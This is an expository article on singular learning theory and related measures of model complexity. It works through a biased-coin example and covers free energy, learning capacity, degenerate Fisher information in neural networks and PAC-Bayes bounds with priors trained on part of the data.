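# Singular learning theory and measuring model complexity by the response to additional data

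## What is model complexity, and why does counting parameters fail for neural networks?

Model complexity measures how much freedom a model has to fit data, or how much information it takes to specify one particular fit. A model is a family of probability distributions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that pick out one member. A straight line through a scatter of points has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. A neural network has one for every weight, often many millions. Classical statistics commonly measures complexity by counting parameters, which works for the line but fails for the network. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators, is one of several approaches that instead measure complexity by how a model responds to data.

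### What a complexity measure is for

The best-known use of a complexity measure is to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its error on fresh ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the classical account, which assigns a capacity to the whole class of functions that a model can express. For yes-or-no classification, the capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The gap can be guaranteed to be small for every data distribution if and only if the capacity is finite, and the guarantee tightens as the capacity shrinks.

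Complexity is also used to compare models. A larger model that contains a smaller one can always fit the training data at least as well, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for size. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) takes the summed training loss at the best fit and adds (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters and n the sample size. Under BIC, the better model is the one with the lower total.

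Model complexity can also mean the number of bits needed to specify where a good solution lies in parameter space. The smaller the fraction of the space the solution occupies, the more bits this takes.

### A coin as the smallest model

All three uses rest on a few definitions, and a biased coin is enough to illustrate them. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the model has one parameter w, its guess at that probability. The loss on a toss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome: −log w for heads and −log(1−w) for tails. The units are nats, about 1.44 bits each. The training loss averages this over the n tosses already seen. The population loss averages it over the coin's true behaviour:

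L(w) = −0.7 log w − 0.3 log(1−w).

The population loss has its lowest value, L0 = 0.611 nats, at w = 0.7. Treating the coin as fair gives a population loss of 0.693 nats, which is an excess loss of 0.082. When the model contains the true distribution, as it does here, the excess loss equals the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. This divergence is the average, over real outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability.

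A prior is a distribution over w, the coin's probability of heads, before any tosses. Here it is flat between 0 and 1. After ten tosses with seven heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by w⁷(1−w)³ and rescales the result to give the posterior, which has mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.13. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the standard deviation is 0.014.

The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the n examples. For a particular sequence of ten tosses with seven heads, it is log 1320, or 7.19 nats. The best single value of w, chosen with hindsight, gives 6.11 nats. The difference of 1.08 nats comes from not knowing w in advance. At 1,000 tosses the difference is about 3.3 nats, and from there every tenfold increase in n adds roughly 1.15, because the difference grows as ½ log n. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau,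 Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, in which free energy grows as a·n + b·log n, where a is the lowest achievable loss and b is the complexity of the model class. For well-behaved models b is d/2, which is where the BIC's penalty comes from.

Counting bits leads to the same ½. The values of w whose excess loss is below a tolerance ε form an interval of width proportional to √ε. Dividing ε by four halves the interval, so specifying w takes one more bit of precision, or half a bit for each halving of ε. With d well-behaved parameters, each halving takes d/2 bits. This is why the parameter count is the right measure of complexity for simple models.

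### Where the count goes wrong

Even in classical theory, the number of parameters does not determine a model's capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α but infinite VC dimension. This means that for any number n, there are n points such that, however they are labelled, some value of α makes the sign of the curve match every label.

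Neural networks show the opposite problem. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a small version of the Inception image classifier, which had 1,649,402 parameters. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, without data augmentation or weight decay (two common safeguards against overfitting). It classified every training image correctly and 85.75% of the test images. When the same network was trained again with random labels on the training images, it still reached 100% on the training set but only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would achieve. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 points to about 90, although the number of parameters had not changed.

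Parameter count also fails to predict test accuracy across architectures trained on the true labels. A fully connected network in the same experiments had 1,735,178 parameters, about 5% more than Inception. It also fitted the training set perfectly, and classified 52.39% of the test images correctly.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think the random labels count against the idea that the training algorithm reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express, since a network confined to a simple class could not have fitted them. They add that no theorem has been refuted. The classical guarantees hold for every data distribution at once, and a rich class may still do well on the distributions that suit it. But any number computed from the architecture alone takes the same value in both of Zhang's runs, so a number that predicts the generalization gap must also depend on the data.

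Counting parameters works even worse for comparing models. For Inception and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the BIC penalty is about 8.9 million nats. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes takes no parameters and has a total loss of about 115,000 nats, so BIC ranks guessing above a network that classifies six out of seven new images correctly. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, trace this result to a mathematical error. The derivation of the penalty assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, which is not true for a neural network.

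### Regular and singular models

A second version of the coin model shows why. It has two weights, a and b, and the probability of heads is 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), an S-shaped function of their product. This is about the smallest possible two-layer network. The true probability of 0.7 requires ab = 0.847, and every point on that curve, such as (1, 0.847) or (2, 0.424), gives the same predictions. The second weight doubles the BIC penalty from ½ log n to log n, although the new model cannot express anything the old one could not. For this coin, the log n term in the free energy still has coefficient ½.

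Real networks have the same redundancy on a large scale. Lau and colleagues worked with deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Each layer in these networks only multiplies its input by a matrix, so a single matrix could compute the same function as the whole stack. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, are also redundant. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, told Filan that scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor does not change the network's behavior.

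Statisticians call a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the predicted probabilities, must be positive definite everywhere, so that a small step in any direction has some effect. A model that breaks either condition is singular. The one-parameter coin is regular: its Fisher information is 1/(w(1−w)), which is always positive. For the two-weight coin the matrix is p(1−p) times

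| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

where p is the probability of heads. The determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 for every choice of weights. Murfet and colleagues show that the matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is likewise degenerate at all nontrivial weights.

When a redundancy is like the curve ab = 0.847, we can subtract the useless directions and count what is left. Murfet and colleagues treat this mild case first. When the excess loss near its minimum is a sum of d′ squares, with d′ smaller than d, the model has d′ effective parameters. If the coin is fair, however, the best weights satisfy ab = 0 and form a cross made of the lines a = 0 and b = 0. At most points of the cross, one direction is free. At the centre, changing either weight alone has no effect, though changing both together alters the predictions, and all four entries of the Fisher matrix are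 zero. The amount of redundancy therefore varies from place to place and depends on which coin generated the data, so no fixed subtraction from d can account for it. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with a number called the learning coefficient, which comes from the geometry of the set of best weights.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, proposed a rival alternative to parameter counting called effective dimensionality, the number of parameter directions that the data determine. They found that it explained much of double descent, the observation that test error can fall, rise and fall again as a network grows, which rules out any simple relation between error and parameter count. Murfet and colleagues object that measures of this type rely on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is degenerate in a singular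 model. At the centre of the cross, the Hessian is zero, so it cannot describe how the loss rises as both weights change. The objection is mathematically sound, but how much it matters for a given network is an empirical question.

### Three meanings of "response to data"

If complexity has to depend on the data, a natural idea is to look at how the model responds to the data. "Response to data" can mean three different things.

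When a model receives more examples from the same distribution, such as ten more tosses of the coin, the posterior narrows, the predictions improve a little, and the free energy rises. Several complexity measures use changes of this kind. *Learning Capacity* (2023) measures how quickly test loss falls as the sample grows. PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees on the test loss of a distribution over parameters, can use part of the data to form a prior and then penalise only the further change that the remaining data cause.

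A Gibbs posterior multiplies the summed loss by an inverse temperature β before combining it with the prior. With β = 2, ten coin tosses with seven heads give exactly the same posterior as twenty tosses with fourteen heads, which is why nβ acts as an effective sample size. In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, LaMont and Wiggins (2017) identify sample size with inverse temperature. With few data, many parameter values remain plausible, much as a hot gas occupies many states. They note that this is only one of at least two ways to draw the analogy. Ten new tosses might give four heads and expose the first ten as a lucky run, whereas doubling the weight of the old tosses only makes the posterior more confident in whatever they showed. But changing β requires no new data. Lau and colleagues lower β, sample weights around those of a trained network, and record how far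 the training loss rises, with a small rise indicating a simple solution.

**Examples from a different distribution.** Changing the coin's probability of heads from 0.7 to 0.7 + h, for some small h, shifts the posterior. With a flat prior, and with the population loss in place of the training loss, the posterior mean of w moves by nβ/(nβ + 2) times h. At an effective sample size of ten, raising the probability by 0.06 raises the mean by 0.05. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced rates of this kind for language models under the name susceptibilities. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, define them as the rate of change divided by nβ. Susceptibilities depend on which average is measured and how the distribution shifts, so they are more a probe of what a model has learned from particular data than a single measure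 of its size.

Complexity measures also differ in what they describe. VC dimension describes a class of functions, while Lau and colleagues want to measure the complexity of one trained network. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of measuring simplicity for a single network, because the result depends on the choice of encoding and they know of no theorem that links it to a small generalization gap. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure the complexity of the data source by how much information its past contains about its future.

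A solution can be simple for a model without being simple in itself. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter, w, between 0 and 1. It mixes the identity function, with weight w⁸, and a random lookup table, with weight 1 − w⁸. Any w below 0.5 gives the identity function a weight of less than 0.4%, so the model is almost entirely the lookup table. To reduce the lookup table's weight to the same level, w must exceed about 0.9995. Specifying a suitable w therefore takes one bit for the lookup table and eleven for the identity function, although the identity function is far easier to describe.

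The question is then which of these responses measures complexity: the response to more examples, to a change of temperature or to a change of distribution. A second question is whether that response measures the complexity of the model class, the trained network or the data.

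## Why would the effect of one more example reveal complexity?

The theory is simplest when the additional examples come from the same distribution. If a learner applies Bayes' rule to a regular model with d parameters, its average loss on the next example after seeing n examples is L0 + d/(2n), where L0 is the lowest average loss the model can achieve. We could therefore work out d by measuring how the loss changes with n, without looking inside the model. The formula can be derived from one identity in probability theory and a short calculation about estimation errors.

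### Free energy as a running total

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first member, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Minus logarithms turn this product into a sum:

F_n = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}).

By the chain rule, the free energy F_n is the sum of the learner's losses on the n examples, where it predicts each example from the ones before it. So F_{n+1} − F_n is the loss on example n + 1.

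For the coin with a flat prior, the posterior after k heads in m tosses gives another head a probability of (k + 1)/(m + 2). Suppose ten tosses give seven heads followed by three tails. The heads have probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, which multiply to 1/8. The tails have probabilities 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11, which multiply to 1/165. The losses are 2.08 nats for the heads and 5.11 for the tails, which add up to the 7.19 nats of free energy found earlier. Reordering the tosses would change the individual losses but not the total.

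*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains the identity in terms of compression. The length of the code for a data set equals the total loss from predicting its members one by one, so the model with the lowest free energy is the one that would have predicted the data best as they arrived.

### The cost of one parameter

Suppose the coin's true probability of heads is 0.7 and the learner's estimate is off by a small amount e. The excess loss is then about e²/(2 × 0.7 × 0.3). After n tosses, e² averages about 0.7 × 0.3/n, so the excess loss averages about 1/(2n).

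The argument depends on the cancellation of the factor 0.7 × 0.3. When predictions are very sensitive to a parameter, an error in it does more harm to them, but the data also determine that parameter more precisely, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each parameter of a regular model therefore adds 1/(2n), whatever its role, and d parameters together add d/(2n).

For the coin, the excess is about 0.005 nats after 100 flips. For a model with 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, it is 0.05 nats. Summed over n examples, the excess is about (d/2) log n, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like log n. Going from 100 flips to 200 adds ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats, to the total for the coin's learner, while going from 10,000 examples to 20,000 adds 347 nats for the learner with 1,000 parameters.

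Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, proved the cumulative version for independent examples drawn from a distribution that the model contains. The KL divergence from the true distribution of n examples to the Bayesian learner's distribution is then (d/2) log n plus a constant. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtained a comparable result for dependent examples whose distribution drifts.

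The same calculation explains two common penalties in model selection. The best-fitting parameters fit some of the noise in the sample, so their training loss averages d/(2n) below L0, while their loss on the next example averages d/(2n) above it. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds n times this gap, which is d, to the summed training loss, so it estimates n times the loss on the next example. BIC, with its penalty of (d/2) log n, estimates the running total of next-example losses, which is larger because the loss exceeded L0 by more on early examples.

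These results are about averages. The loss on a single toss is 0.36 nats for heads and 1.20 for tails, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Someone who compared raw losses with L0 would have to repeat the 100-flip experiment about 6,000 times before the standard error fell to 0.005 nats, the size of the effect.

### Why use the difference and not the total?

For large n, the average free energy of a regular model is

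nL0 + (d/2) log n + c,

where c does not depend on n. Only the middle term counts parameters. The first term is much the largest, and it measures how noisy the data are. The constant c depends on the prior. Taking the increase from one example to the next removes c, and comparing successive increases removes L0 as well.

Removing c matters because the choice of prior is often arbitrary. If the unknown parameter is the mean of a normal distribution, a prior ten times as wide adds about 2.3 nats to the free energy at every large n, which equals ½ log n at n = 100. But the wider prior barely changes the loss on the next example once the data outweigh the prior. LaMont and Wiggins tested the extreme case, using uninformative priors over unbounded ranges to compare five models, one of which was a normal distribution with no adjustable parameters. Bayes' rule gave that model a probability of 1,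 whichever of the five had generated the data.

### Complexity as what the past reveals about the future

Bialek and colleagues arrived at a similar subtraction by studying data sources. They simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins interacted with a fixed strength. In the second, they drew a new strength at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, they also let distant spins interact, and redrew all the strengths at the same intervals. They then computed the entropy of strings of N consecutive spins, which is the average loss of someone who knows the strings' true probabilities.

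Entropy looked much the same for all three chains, growing in proportion to N. When the researchers subtracted this linear part, the remainder stayed constant for the first chain, grew logarithmically for the second and grew as a power of N for the third. In the first chain, only the latest spin helps predict the next one. In the second, a longer string gives a better estimate of one unknown interaction strength. In the third, longer strings make weaker and more distant interactions detectable, so there is always more to learn.

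Predictive information, their name for the information the past provides about the future, is the entropy of the past plus the entropy of the future, minus the entropy of both together. The linear parts of these entropies cancel. If the future is unlimited, the result equals the remainder that distinguished the three chains. For data from a regular model with d unknown parameters, it grows as (d/2) log n, and each new example adds d/(2n).

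*Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* shows that the learner's total excess loss, averaged over parameters drawn from the prior, equals the information that the examples carry about the parameters, with both measured in nats. Estimating more parameters takes more information, so the excess loss of a model with more parameters falls more slowly.

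Bialek and colleagues go further and argue that the growing part of the entropy is the only reasonable measure of a source's complexity. They start with Shannon's requirements for a measure of information, which only entropy satisfies, and add two more. The measure must stay the same when someone records the signal in different units, which rules out the linear term. It must also stay the same when someone mixes neighbouring data points within a short window, which rules out constant terms and leaves only the nonlinear terms that grow without limit.

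The second added requirement is reasonable for a long time series, but it means the measure describes very large samples. At a fixed sample size, the discarded constant can be as large as the logarithm, as in the wide prior example.

### Sample size as inverse temperature

Sample size is analogous to inverse temperature because the two occupy the same place in similar formulas. A physical system occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−βE), where β is the inverse temperature. A Bayesian posterior weights each parameter value by the prior times e^(−n × training loss), where n is the sample size, so training loss corresponds to energy.

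Bialek and colleagues use this picture to derive the logarithm a second way. In a regular model, the fraction of the prior within a KL divergence D of the truth is proportional to D^(d/2) when D is small. Averaging e^(−nD) over the prior then gives a result proportional to n^(−d/2), whose negative logarithm is (d/2) log n plus a constant. They note that a redundant description can lower the exponent below d/2, a case that singular learning theory treats in full.

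LaMont and Wiggins took the analogy one step further. The heat capacity of a physical system is the rate at which its average energy U rises with temperature T. Since T = 1/β, this rate equals −β² dU/dβ. LaMont and Wiggins replaced β with n and took U to be the average loss on the next example. The result is the learning capacity:

C = −n² dU/dn.

Sample size is a whole number, so the derivative stands for the difference in U between successive values of n. For a regular model, U = L0 + d/(2n) and its slope is −d/(2n²), so C = d/2. C settles at a constant because the factor n² exactly offsets the flattening of the learning curve.

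The corresponding result in physics is the equipartition theorem. At temperature T, a weight jiggling on a spring has an average potential energy of T/2, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, whether the spring is stiff or slack. A stiff spring stores more energy for a given displacement, but the weight moves less, and the two effects cancel. The coin's 0.7 × 0.3 cancelled for the same reason. Replacing T with 1/n gives 1/(2n) per parameter.

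For singular models, LaMont and Wiggins obtain C = γ/2 from Watanabe's formula for the free energy. Their γ equals 2λ, so the learning capacity at large n is the learning coefficient λ. Their free energy is F_n divided by n, the number of examples.

*Learning Capacity* calls the substitution of n for β "just a pattern matching exercise". Watanabe instead varies β itself. LaMont and Wiggins considered varying β but preferred to vary n, partly because only β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference and partly because the average energy in Watanabe's version is not the loss on new data.

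In a regular model at β = 1, the training loss averaged over the posterior is L0, because the best fit lies d/(2n) below L0 on average and the spread of the posterior adds d/(2n) back. The average loss on the next example is higher, at L0 + d/(2n). Raising the temperature 1/(nβ) with the data fixed increases the average training loss at a rate of d/2, which is also the coefficient of 1/n in the loss on the next example. With plenty of data, changing either the temperature or n would therefore recover d.

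### Parameters that freeze

Equipartition can fail in physics. When a system is too cold to reach even the first excited quantum state of some motion, that motion stops contributing to the heat capacity, and physicists say it has frozen out. LaMont and Wiggins found similar effects in statistical models at both very low and very high temperatures.

Their simplest example is a normal distribution whose mean has d unknown components, each with a normal prior. The prior is worth N₀ observations, where N₀ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. The free energy exceeds nL0 by (d/2) log(1 + n/N₀) on average, and differentiating twice gives

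C = (d/2) / (1 + N₀/n)².

When n is ten times N₀, the capacity is 83% of d/2. It falls to 25% when n equals N₀ and to less than 1% when n is a tenth of N₀. With so little data, the prior constrains the parameters more than the examples do, so the next example has little effect. LaMont and Wiggins call this high-temperature freeze-out, because a small sample corresponds to a high temperature.

Now suppose the parameters of a 1,000-parameter model differ, with N₀ equal to 10 for 100 of them and ten million for the other 900. At n = 10,000, the first group contributes almost 50 to the capacity and the second less than 0.001, so the model learns as if it had 100 parameters. The other 900 would begin to add noticeably to the capacity only as the sample grew into the millions.

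This helps explain sloppy models, which predict well despite having many poorly determined parameters. Systems biology has many examples. Under an existing definition, a model is sloppy when the eigenvalues of its Fisher information matrix spread over many orders of magnitude. LaMont and Wiggins object that these eigenvalues depend on how the model is parameterized. They also point out that a normal model with very unequal noise in its components would satisfy the definition, though it learns like any other regular model. They propose to call a model sloppy when C is less than d/2, meaning that the model's structure, not the data, fixes some of its parameters.

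One test case models the lifetimes of molecules from two chemical species. It has three free parameters: two decay rates and the proportion of each species. At n = 100, the learning capacity was 1.5 when the species were equally common and decayed at rates of 1 and 10, as equipartition predicts for three parameters. It was 0.61 when only one species was present. The second decay rate then has no effect on the predictions, so the model behaves almost as if it had a single parameter.

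Freezing at low temperature, meaning with many examples, requires parameters that can take only discrete values. LaMont and Wiggins restricted the mean of a normal distribution to whole numbers and set the noise variance to 15. With fewer than about 15 examples, the uncertainty in the mean is wider than the spacing between whole numbers, and the capacity C is close to ½ per component. With far more examples, the right whole number is almost certain, so C falls to zero because another example adds almost no information.

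The capacity can also exceed d/2. If data fall uniformly between 0 and an unknown endpoint L, the model has one parameter, but LaMont and Wiggins calculate C = 1. When a learner sets L slightly too high, the excess loss rises in proportion to the error, whereas for the coin it rises with the square of the error. Halving the excess loss therefore takes one more bit of precision in L, compared with half a bit for the coin. Learning capacity measures the precision that good prediction requires, which matches the parameter count only when the loss has the curved minimum of a regular model.

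### Where the argument can break down

The chain rule is exact for a learner that updates a full posterior, but not for one that keeps only the best-fitting parameters. If the first toss of a coin lands heads, for example, the best-fitting model predicts heads with certainty, so tails on the second toss would give infinite loss. Gradient descent also produces a single set of weights. The learning capacity of networks trained this way is measured from their test losses at different sample sizes, so even where the definition still makes sense, the Bayesian derivation does not guarantee that the result counts parameters.

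The model must also stay the same as the data accumulate. Bialek and colleagues consider a histogram whose number of bins grows as n^ν, with ν between 0 and 1. Adding up the excess from each example gives a total proportional to n^ν. Substituting the number of bins for d in (d/2) log n would wrongly add a factor of log n, because it ignores that the newest bins have had less data than the oldest. For such a source, the learning capacity also grows as n^ν instead of settling to a constant.

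Written English may be a source of this type. In Shannon's experiments, people guessed the next letter of a text, and a reanalysis cited by Bialek and colleagues found a component of the entropy that grew as the square root of the text's length. If that is right, quadrupling the amount of text would double this component's contribution to the capacity, and no fixed number of parameters would describe what there is to learn.

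The last condition is that the sample is large enough, which can mean very large even for a model with one parameter. Bialek and colleagues give an example with a wave-shaped probability density, proportional to exp(−sin αx) for x between 0 and 2π, and a prior that allows α to be very large. With a small sample, some large, wrong value of α usually puts a crest of the wave at almost every data point. Another example does not help until the sample is big enough to rule out every such value. The estimate then moves quickly to the truth, and the total excess approaches ½ log n. The sample size needed depends on the width of the prior, and no size is enough for every prior.

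Neural networks can be far outside the range where the formula applies. For Zhang's Inception network, d/(2n) is 16.5 nats, while guessing uniformly among the ten classes has a loss of only 2.3 nats per image.

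## What do PAC-Bayes bounds gain from a prior trained on part of the data?

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the population loss of a distribution over parameters in terms of its training loss and a penalty that grows with its KL divergence from a prior. Unlike the formula d/(2n), they hold at every sample size, and they don't require the learner to follow Bayes' rule. If the prior ignores the data, the penalty for a neural network is often so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Training the prior on part of the data can make the penalty much smaller, but the penalty then covers only what the network learned from the rest of the data.

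### The bound and its largest term

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to a randomised classifier, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, so the error rate, which counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, replaces the log loss of the coin examples. The prior P must be independent of the n examples in the bound. Q can be any distribution, and it is called the posterior even when it doesn't come from Bayes' rule.

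Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, work with the linear version of the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L_n(Q)/t + [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)] / [2t(1−t)n].

L(Q) and L_n(Q) are the population loss and the training loss, each averaged over Q. The trade-off parameter t is between 0 and 1 and fixed in advance. Dziugaite and colleagues call it β, but it is not the inverse temperature. With t = ½, the bound is 2L_n(Q) + 2(KL + log(1/δ))/n.

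The two parameters are related, though. Because the bound holds for every Q at once, the learner can choose the Q that minimizes it. This Q is a Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature 2(1−t), which is 1 when t = ½. In that case, the minimum of n·L_n(Q) + KL(Q‖P) is the free energy, with errors counted in place of log losses.

The KL term is usually the largest part of the bound. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with t = ½ and δ = 0.05, a KL of 6,000 nats adds 0.2 to the bound, while the confidence term, log(1/δ), adds 0.0001. The KL can easily be much larger. If P and Q are both normal, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A weight that moves by σ during training adds half a nat, so a million such weights add 500,000 nats and push the bound above 16. Such a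 bound is called vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

A larger σ would reduce the KL, but the added noise in the weights would make the predictions worse. The only other way to reduce it is to use a prior centered near the weights that training will reach.

### The best prior that has seen no data

Suppose an oracle knows the data distribution but not the particular sample. For a fixed learning algorithm, which prior should it choose? Let P* be the average of the posteriors that the algorithm would produce over all possible samples. For any other prior P, the expected KL splits in two:

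E KL(Q‖P) = E KL(Q‖P*) + KL(P*‖P).

The second term is zero only when the prior P equals the average posterior P*, so P* gives the smallest expected bound. Dziugaite and colleagues call P* the oracle prior and trace the idea to Langford and Blum in 2003.

The first term is the mutual information between the weights and the sample. It is the average number of nats that someone who knew the data distribution would learn about the training set by looking at weights drawn from Q. If an algorithm reached the same weights from every sample, the mutual information would be zero, however complex the weights. The oracle prior already includes what the network would learn from any sample, so the KL measures only what is specific to this sample.

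### Letting the prior see some of the examples

The prior may depend in any way on m of the n examples, provided that the training loss and the sample size in the bound come from the other n − m. The algorithm still trains on all n. The same rule holds outside image classification. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), which applies PAC-Bayes to the choice of prompts for language models, requires the prior's data to be distinct from the data used to measure the loss, unless the bound accounts for their influence.

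When the first m examples are known, the best prior is the posterior averaged over all samples that contain them, called the data-dependent oracle prior. The expected KL divergence between the posterior and this prior is the conditional mutual information between the weights and the sample given the first m examples, which measures how much information the weights gain from the remaining data.

The gain has a cost, because the penalty is now divided by n − m and not by n. Write I for the full mutual information and I_m for the part that concerns the first m examples, so that the conditional mutual information is I − I_m. Comparing the two bounds shows that the data-dependent prior does at least as well when

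I/n − (I − I_m)/(n − m) ≥ 2(1−t)B + log(1/δ) · [1/(n−m) − 1/n].

The left side is the fall in information per example. B is the posterior's average loss on the remaining n − m examples minus its average loss on all n. It is zero on average if we pick the m examples at random. The last term is tiny for large samples. For example, it is 0.00005 when the prior is trained on half of MNIST. If we neglect both terms on the right, the condition becomes I_m/I ≥ m/n, which means that the examples used to train the prior must account for at least their proportional share of the information in the weights.

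That condition is more demanding than it looks. A learner that treats all its examples alike can at best avoid a loss. Suppose a learner records the proportion of heads in ten tosses. From that proportion we can infer little about the first toss, but once we know the other nine, we can infer the tenth exactly. When examples are independent, the learner's output reveals more about each one the more of the others we know, so the first few account for no more than their share of the information in the output about the sample. For such a learner, an oracle that knows the distribution gains nothing from looking at the sample.

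Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, processes examples in order, often with shrinking steps, so early examples can have far more influence than later ones.

Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a toy problem around this fact. Each of 100 examples has a label of +1 or −1 and two groups of inputs. The first group is the label times a fixed vector, so it reveals the label. The second group is much larger and is pure noise. The learner starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples once. For each example, it multiplies the input vector by the label and a step size, then adds the result to the weights. The step size is 1 for the first example, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. At the end, the learner adds random noise to the weights of the second group. The first example contributes 61% of the variance that the examples put into those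 weights, and the first 24 together contribute 98%.

Even someone who knows the true distribution cannot predict the noise in the first few examples, and without data in the prior the expected bound provably exceeds 1, which guarantees nothing. When the prior is trained on the first 24 examples, the expected bound falls to about 0.15, which is a useful guarantee. The researchers chose the dimensions and noise levels to produce this result, so it does not show how often real networks behave the same way.

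Using data also helps because nobody has the oracle prior. In practice, the alternative to using data is a generic prior, often centred on the random initial weights. A few thousand examples can give a much better idea of where training will end.

### What happened with real networks

For neural networks, Dziugaite and colleagues used normal distributions for both the prior and the posterior. They centred the posterior on the weights that SGD reached after training on all the data. To find a centre for the prior, they ran SGD again from the same initial weights on only the first part of the data, keeping the examples in the same order. With the widths fixed, the centres' contribution to the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between them divided by the number of examples not used to train the prior.

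These pairs ended much closer together than two independent runs of SGD, which can end far apart. The researchers infer that most of the variability in SGD arises early in training. The fraction of the data that minimised the scaled distance depended on the network. It was more than 20% for a fully connected network on MNIST and below 10% for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

They also tried to imitate the oracle by replacing the examples withheld from the prior with a second, independent training set, which they call a ghost sample. Once the prior had been trained on 40% of the real data, the ghost sample brought it no closer to the final weights.

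The best new bound on MNIST was about 11%, at 95% confidence. The previous best published bound was 46%, from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which compresses a trained network and derives a bound from its compressed size. The new bounds were looser when SGD continued to a lower training error, probably because the extra steps moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

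In another experiment, the researchers trained the posterior to minimise the bound itself. On CIFAR-10, using the convolutional network ResNet-20, they obtained an error of about 20% and a bound of 23%. With ordinary training, the same network had an error of about 16%.

These were the figures of 2020, and they soon improved. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, computed bounds with and without data in the prior for five image datasets:

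| Dataset | Bound on error, prior fixed in advance | Bound on error, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Their data-dependent figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are only a little better than the 1.5% and 16.7% they credit to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whose *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) combined trained priors with direct minimisation of the bound. More recent work has focused less on lowering the figures in the right-hand column than on avoiding the data split used to produce them.

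### Keeping all the data in the bound

Splitting the data wastes information. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* that the bound depends on how many examples the prior has not seen, but not on how many it has, so it treats a prior trained on ten examples the same as one trained on ten thousand. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares the procedure to a leaky pipeline because it loses the confidence gained so far each time a posterior becomes the next prior.

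One way to avoid the split is to use differential privacy, which was developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, reasoned that a prior that depends very little on any individual example should behave as if it depended only on the distribution, which PAC-Bayes allows. They proved a bound that uses the same examples to train the prior and measure the loss, but includes an extra penalty.

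For realistic settings, *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) puts this penalty at 2ε². The penalty applies to a version of the bound that limits the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads at the training error rate and one that does so at the true error rate. If ε is 0.1, the penalty is 0.02. For a classifier with 10% training error, that alone raises the upper bound on the true error to about 17%.

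Few practical training algorithms are private in this strict sense. Dziugaite and Roy needed samples from a Gibbs posterior and approximated them with a noisy form of gradient descent, which their guarantee does not formally cover. *From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) extends the theory to weaker kinds of privacy, so that it applies to DP-SGD, an established algorithm that limits each example's influence on each step and then adds noise. The extra penalty is an upper limit on the max-information, a worst-case measure of how strongly the prior depends on the data.

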